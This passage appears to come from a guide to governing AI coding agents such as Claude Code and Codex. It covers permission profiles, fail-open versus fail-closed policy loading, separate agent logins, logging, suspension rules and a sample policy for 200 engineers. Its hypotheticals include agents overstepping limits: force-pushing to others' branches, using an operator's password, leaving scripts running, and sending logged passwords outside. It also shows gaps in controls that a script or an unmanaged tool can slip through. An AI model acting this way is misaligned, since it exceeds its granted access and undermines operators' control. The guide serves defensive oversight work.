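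Vendors also add features that existing rules don't cover. Codex has named permission profiles, which combine file and network limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that once an administrator lists the permitted profiles, Codex denies all others, including any OpenAI adds later. But features that the requirements file doesn't cover remain unrestricted, so someone should read the release notes before the company installs an update.

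### Different limits for different groups

Codex lets an administrator assign a different set of requirements to each group of users. A user who belongs to several groups gets only the first matching set, so each set has to be complete. Suppose the first set limits contractors to the read-only sandbox, and the second requires approval prompts for the billing team. A contractor on the billing team gets the read-only sandbox but not the prompts.

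Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether settings delivered through its servers can differ by group. *Managed settings* says Enterprise customers can give each group its own configuration this way, while *Server-managed settings* says the settings apply to everyone in the organization and per-group configurations aren't supported yet. Installing a different settings file on each group's machines works in either case.

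Limits can also depend on the machine. In Codex, an administrator can allow file changes on build machines but not on laptops by matching the machines' names. OpenAI warns that a name doesn't prove which device is in use, so this is a convenience and doesn't protect against someone who renames a laptop.

### Giving the agent fewer rights than its operator

An agent that runs under its operator's login can usually delete whatever the operator can. A billing analyst may need to edit customer records, but an agent correcting a date on the invoice page doesn't need that access.

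Codex's permission profiles can narrow the agent's access without changing the analyst's. A profile might let the agent write in the project folder, block its access to the password files there, and let it connect only to the code repository. If one rule allows access to a path and another denies it, the denial takes precedence.

Claude Code's deny rules are less complete. They stop Claude's own file tools and common commands from opening a forbidden file, but they don't stop a Python script from opening it. Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox, which applies to every process a command starts.

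A separate login for the agent is stronger still, because the database or repository enforces the login's limits whatever tool the agent uses. If the agent's login can read invoices but not change them, the analyst can't accidentally approve a change. The logs will also show whether the analyst or the agent took each action. But the agent must not be able to find the analyst's password, or it may use that instead.

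### When the policy can't load

An agent may be unable to load the company's policy because the network is down or the file contains a typo. Software "fails open" if it then runs without the policy, and "fails closed" if it stops or applies stricter limits.

Claude Code can fetch a policy from Anthropic's servers at startup and every hour. If the fetch fails, it normally uses its last saved copy. Without a saved copy, it starts without the server's policy, though any policy file on the machine still applies. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead, and should put that setting on the machine itself so it covers the first launch. Anthropic can also require some organizations' policies to load before a session starts.

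These protections don't apply when a developer points Claude Code at a different cloud provider or network address, because Claude Code then doesn't fetch the server-managed settings. Anthropic describes these settings as "not a security boundary" and recommends settings on company-managed devices for stronger enforcement.

OpenAI's documentation for Codex disagrees with the code. As of June 2026, the documentation states that Codex continues without a company's cloud requirements if it has no valid saved copy and can't fetch one. *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of Codex's change history, shows that the developers added this fetch in January and still planned to make it fail closed. A later version of the code does so for Business and Enterprise accounts. It makes up to five attempts to fetch the requirements within 15 seconds and, if they fail, refuses to load its configuration. Either OpenAI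 had not updated the documentation or the behavior changed again, so a company should test the version it uses.

CoCo is a coding agent from Snowflake, a data platform company. According to Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*, as of November, CoCo applies a restrictive fallback and displays a warning if the organization's policy file is malformed, but runs with the user's own settings if the file is missing.

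| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch fails, valid saved copy exists | Uses the copy | Uses the copy | Reads a local file instead |
| Fetch fails, no saved copy | Normally starts without the server's policy | Starts without it (documentation) or refuses (code) | Reads a local file instead |
| Local policy file is malformed | Refuses to start | Test before relying on it | Restricted mode |
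| Local policy file is missing | Starts without that file | Test before relying on it | User's own settings |

Snowflake's fallback handles typing errors well. One misplaced comma in a policy file on 200 laptops would stop Claude Code on all of them, while CoCo users could presumably still do some work. But neither product treats a missing file as an error, and the file will be missing from any new laptop the company forgets to set up. Claude Code can also start without a policy if an administrator has restricted the file so tightly that the program can't read it.

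Two valid policies can also conflict. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one setting and ignores most settings from the others. A company could ban bypass mode in a file on each laptop, then lose the ban without warning by adding an announcement to the server's settings. Claude Code's status command lists the sources it skipped.

The company should therefore test the agent's behavior as well as read the settings. On a spare laptop with no saved policy, an administrator can block the policy server, start the agent and try to turn on a forbidden mode. Repeating the test with a malformed file and a missing file takes a few more minutes. Testing is also the only way to settle some details of CoCo, because Snowflake gives conflicting accounts of whether a tool outside the administrator's allowed list can run when the default is "allow".

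### Tools outside the company's settings

Managed settings for Claude Code have no effect on other tools. An engineer who can't use bypass mode could install a different agent, sign in with a personal account or run an open-weight model.

Even Anthropic's products don't all read the same policy. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud don't read the settings file on an engineer's laptop. Sessions in Cowork, a feature of the Claude desktop app, don't fetch the company's Claude Code settings from Anthropic's servers. A company therefore needs to list every way its staff can start an agent and, for each one, either deliver a policy or turn the feature off.

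Blocking unapproved programs on work laptops helps, but limits on data and logins matter more. If a customer database accepts connections only from approved machines, an unapproved agent on a personal computer can't reach it. This doesn't protect code an engineer has already copied elsewhere.

The company should also find out why people use unapproved tools. Some may want a feature that the approved agent lacks, and others may be avoiding prompts. The company could promise to decide on any new tool within five working days and, for the first month, not to punish anyone who reports an unapproved tool they already use. This would probably reveal more tools than threats would, although the people taking the greatest risks may stay silent.

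### How long a permission should last

A permission should last only as long as the facts behind it are likely to stay true. A backup that an approver checked this morning may be out of date tonight, so an approval based on it should last only hours. An operator's ability to stop an agent changes more slowly, so a test of that ability can stay valid for months.

Some products already limit approvals this way. In Codex's browser tool, approval for an ordinary website can last for one turn (Codex's work on one message) or a whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. Members can also save an "Always allow" approval, unless administrators prevent it.

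A settings file normally stays in force until somebody changes it. To give someone auto mode for only 30 days, a company can use a login or group membership that expires on its own. Otherwise, an administrator has to remember to remove the permission, and nobody complains if it stays in place.

Withdrawing a permission early also takes time. Claude Code checks for new server settings every hour, so a ban on auto mode sent at a random moment takes 30 minutes on average to reach a running session. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in that time. Anthropic says a session already in auto mode leaves it when the ban arrives, but older versions stayed in auto mode until the session ended.

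In an emergency, the administrator should first disable the agent's logins, then stop the session and anything it started, and only then change the policy. Disabling the logins comes first because it also stops scripts that would keep running after the agent has stopped.

### Logs and near misses

A useful log records who turned on a mode, on which machine, with which model and policy, and what the agent then did. The company should store it where the agent can't change it.

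Anthropic provides audit records of changes to server-managed settings, including the account, the device, and the old and new values. Because these records cover settings rather than actions, they can show that an administrator re-enabled bypass mode but not what an agent later deleted.

Privacy settings can make an investigation harder. OpenAI recommends leaving the text of users' prompts out of Codex's logs unless company policy explicitly allows storing it. That protects confidential information, but without the prompts, an investigator who sees a deletion can't tell whether the user asked for it. One compromise is to keep the prompts for a short time and require two people to open them.

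A near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't, such as a force push that the server rejected. A report needs to include only what the operator asked for, what the agent tried, what stopped it and what it could have damaged. The last two are especially useful. If the only thing that stopped a deletion was a colleague who happened to be watching, the company has learned that a safeguard is missing.

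Operators won't report near misses if each report puts their permission at risk. The company could promise not to suspend anyone for an honest mistake reported within a day, while making clear that this doesn't cover deliberate rule-breaking. It should also tell whoever made the report what changed as a result, or people will reasonably conclude that nobody reads the reports.

### Suspension and appeal

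The company should decide in advance what leads to a suspension, because after an accident it will be under pressure to blame someone. The response should depend on the cause:

- If an agent exceeds clear written limits, the company pauses that use for everyone until it knows why. Suspending only the operator would leave other people running the same faulty agent.
- If an operator turns off logging or lends someone an emergency login, the company suspends that operator's permission the same day.
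- If an operator twice misses a planted harmful action, the operator repeats the practical test.

A suspended operator should still be able to practice in a disposable sandbox, because that is the safest way to regain the missing skill.

An appeal should go to someone who neither imposed the suspension nor reports to the person who did. The operator needs to see the relevant log and have a chance to explain it, because the log may show a large deletion but not that a customer asked for it in a meeting. The decision, made within five working days, could restore the permission, narrow it or require a retest. If appeals overturn most suspensions, the triggers are probably too sensitive.

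### Reassessment after a change

A substantial change to the model, tools or environment calls for reviewing existing approvals as well as retesting operators. Claude Code lets administrators set a minimum and a maximum version. The maximum gives them time to check an update before everyone receives it, but it also delays security fixes, so the delay needs a deadline, such as five working days. The minimum stops an outdated version from starting, but doesn't end a session already running.

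Giving an agent a new tool can matter more than giving it a new model. An agent that gains access to the payment system can cause losses it couldn't cause before, even if its behavior hasn't changed.

Changes in the environment are the easiest to miss. Suppose someone copies real customer records into a development database to reproduce a bug. The agent, operator and settings haven't changed, but a mistake can now leak customers' data. The person copying the data may not know that anyone uses an agent there, so the company should regularly scan development databases for real records.

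### Measures that show whether a rule works

Some numbers show only that people are following a procedure. The company also needs to know whether the procedure prevents harm.

| Shows activity | Gives better evidence |
|---|---|
| People who completed a course | Share who can stop an agent and restore lost work in a drill |
| Approvals signed | Share of planted bad requests that approvers refuse, and of good requests they refuse by mistake |
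| Actions blocked | Harmful actions per 1,000 sessions, including those that people discover later |
| Laptops with a policy file | Laptops on which an attempt to start a banned mode fails |
| Permissions withdrawn | Time between the decision and the agent's last action |

The number of blocked actions is particularly easy to misread. If it rises from 40 to 80 while the agents' total actions rise from 10,000 to 40,000, the share of actions blocked falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. The agents may be causing problems less often, or the reviewer may be missing more of them. The only way to find out which is to check the actions that went through.

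Serious accidents are usually too rare for one company to tell whether a rule has reduced them. Suppose a company averages two a year, introduces a rule and then has none for a year. If accidents happen independently and the rule does nothing, the chance of a year without one is still about 14% (*e*⁻²).

To test a rule more directly, the company could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare them with the rest for three months. It should also measure delays and the use of unapproved tools, because a rule can appear to prevent accidents if it moves work to places where nobody records them.

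### A policy for 200 engineers

Consider a firm with 200 engineers, 20 of them senior, who all use Claude Code. It sorts their work into four environments:

- A disposable sandbox has public code, no logins that work elsewhere, and only the network access that a task needs.
- Ordinary development uses the teams' repositories and invented data.
- Shared data means databases that several teams use, often with customer records.
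- Live production runs the services that customers use.

"Qualified" means an engineer has passed the practical test for the relevant mode within the past six months. Each entry in the table shows who may enable the mode, for how long and with whose approval.

| Environment | Manual mode | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable sandbox | Any engineer; no time limit; no approval | Any engineer; no time limit; no approval | Any engineer; one day, then the sandbox is gone; no approval |
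| Ordinary development | Any engineer on their own branches, no time limit or approval; qualified engineers on shared branches, six months, examiner | Same as Manual mode | Qualified engineers on a separate build machine; two hours; platform team |
| Shared data | Qualified engineers with access to the data; one task, up to 30 days; data owner | Same, but the agent can change only a copy | Nobody |
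| Live production | Qualified engineers on that service; one change, up to two hours; a second qualified engineer | On-call engineers with a read-only login; two hours; no advance approval, but the operations manager reviews it the next day | Nobody |

Beginners can use auto mode in ordinary development because without it they would have to answer approval prompts, which ordinary testers handled badly. The firm limits the agent's access instead. Until an engineer qualifies, the repository server lets the agent's login write only to that engineer's own branches.

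Claude Code's mode settings can't distinguish a test database from a live one, so the firm uses separate machines and logins for test and live work. It installs a settings file on each machine instead of using Anthropic's servers, because a company-wide server policy would override the local files. It also turns off cloud sessions, because those files wouldn't apply there.

The workload looks manageable. If 150 engineers hold the six-month qualification, the firm runs 300 renewals a year, or about six a week. With half-hour retests, examiners would spend about three hours a week on renewals in total, though the first full tests will take longer. If 40 engineers request access to shared data each month and each request takes 15 minutes, six data owners would each spend an hour and 40 minutes a month.

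### Three engineers under the policy

A new engineer spends the first morning running an agent in bypass mode in a disposable sandbox and watching it make mistakes. That afternoon, the engineer uses auto mode to correct the date on the invoice page. The agent proposes a force push to a colleague's branch, and the classifier blocks it. If the classifier had missed the push, the server would have rejected it because the agent's login can't write to that branch.

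Three weeks later the engineer takes the practical test and fails the last part, because a script keeps running after the engineer stops the agent. A colleague shows the engineer how to find such scripts, and the engineer passes a week later. The agent's login then gets access to the team's shared branches for six months, after which the access ends automatically unless the engineer renews the qualification.

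A senior engineer with fifteen years' experience wants an agent to merge duplicate customer records that the finance and support teams both use. The engineer takes the test first, because seniority doesn't replace it. The engineer then sends the data owner a request that lists the tables, the backup and a ten-day period. The owner confirms that the backup exists and approves the request.

The agent works in auto mode on a copy of the records. The senior engineer checks a random sample and some cases chosen for their difficulty, and finds that the agent has merged a father and son with the same name and address. After correcting the matching rule, the engineer makes the change to the real tables in manual mode. The agent's login expires on the tenth day, even though the engineer has forgotten about it.

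An on-call engineer gets an alert at 2:10 a.m. because customers can't pay. The engineer opens a diagnostic machine, which starts a two-hour read-only login and notifies the operations manager. In auto mode, the agent searches the logs and finds that the latest release contains the wrong address for the bank's system. It suggests restoring the previous release.

The engineer moves to a machine that allows only Manual mode and calls the second on-call engineer. That colleague looks up what the command will change before hearing the explanation, then agrees. Payments resume at 2:40. If nobody had answered within ten minutes, the engineer could have acted alone under the policy, but only from a prepared list of emergency actions. The operations manager reviews the log the next day.

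### How each rule could fail

| Rule | How it could fail | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may use any mode in a disposable sandbox | An engineer signs in to the company's repository from the sandbox to fetch one file | The repository rejects logins from sandboxes |
| Beginners' agents may write only to their own branches | An automatic process tests every new branch against a database that other teams use | Tests of those branches run without shared logins |
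| A qualification lasts six months | A new model makes mistakes that the test didn't cover | A short retest before the new model's release |
| The platform team may approve bypass mode for two hours | The backup exists, but nobody can restore it | The team restores one file before approving |
| A data owner approves work on shared data | The owner approves every request from senior colleagues | Planted requests that deserve refusal |
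| Auto mode may change only a copy of shared data | The copy still sends emails to real customers | The copy has no connection to the email system |
| A second engineer checks production changes | A tired colleague agrees without checking | The colleague writes down the expected effect first |
| On-call agents have read-only access | The agent sends passwords from the logs to an outside address | The diagnostic machine connects only to approved addresses |
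| An on-call engineer may act alone from a prepared list | The previous release can't read data that the new one has written | Each action on the list states when it is unsafe |
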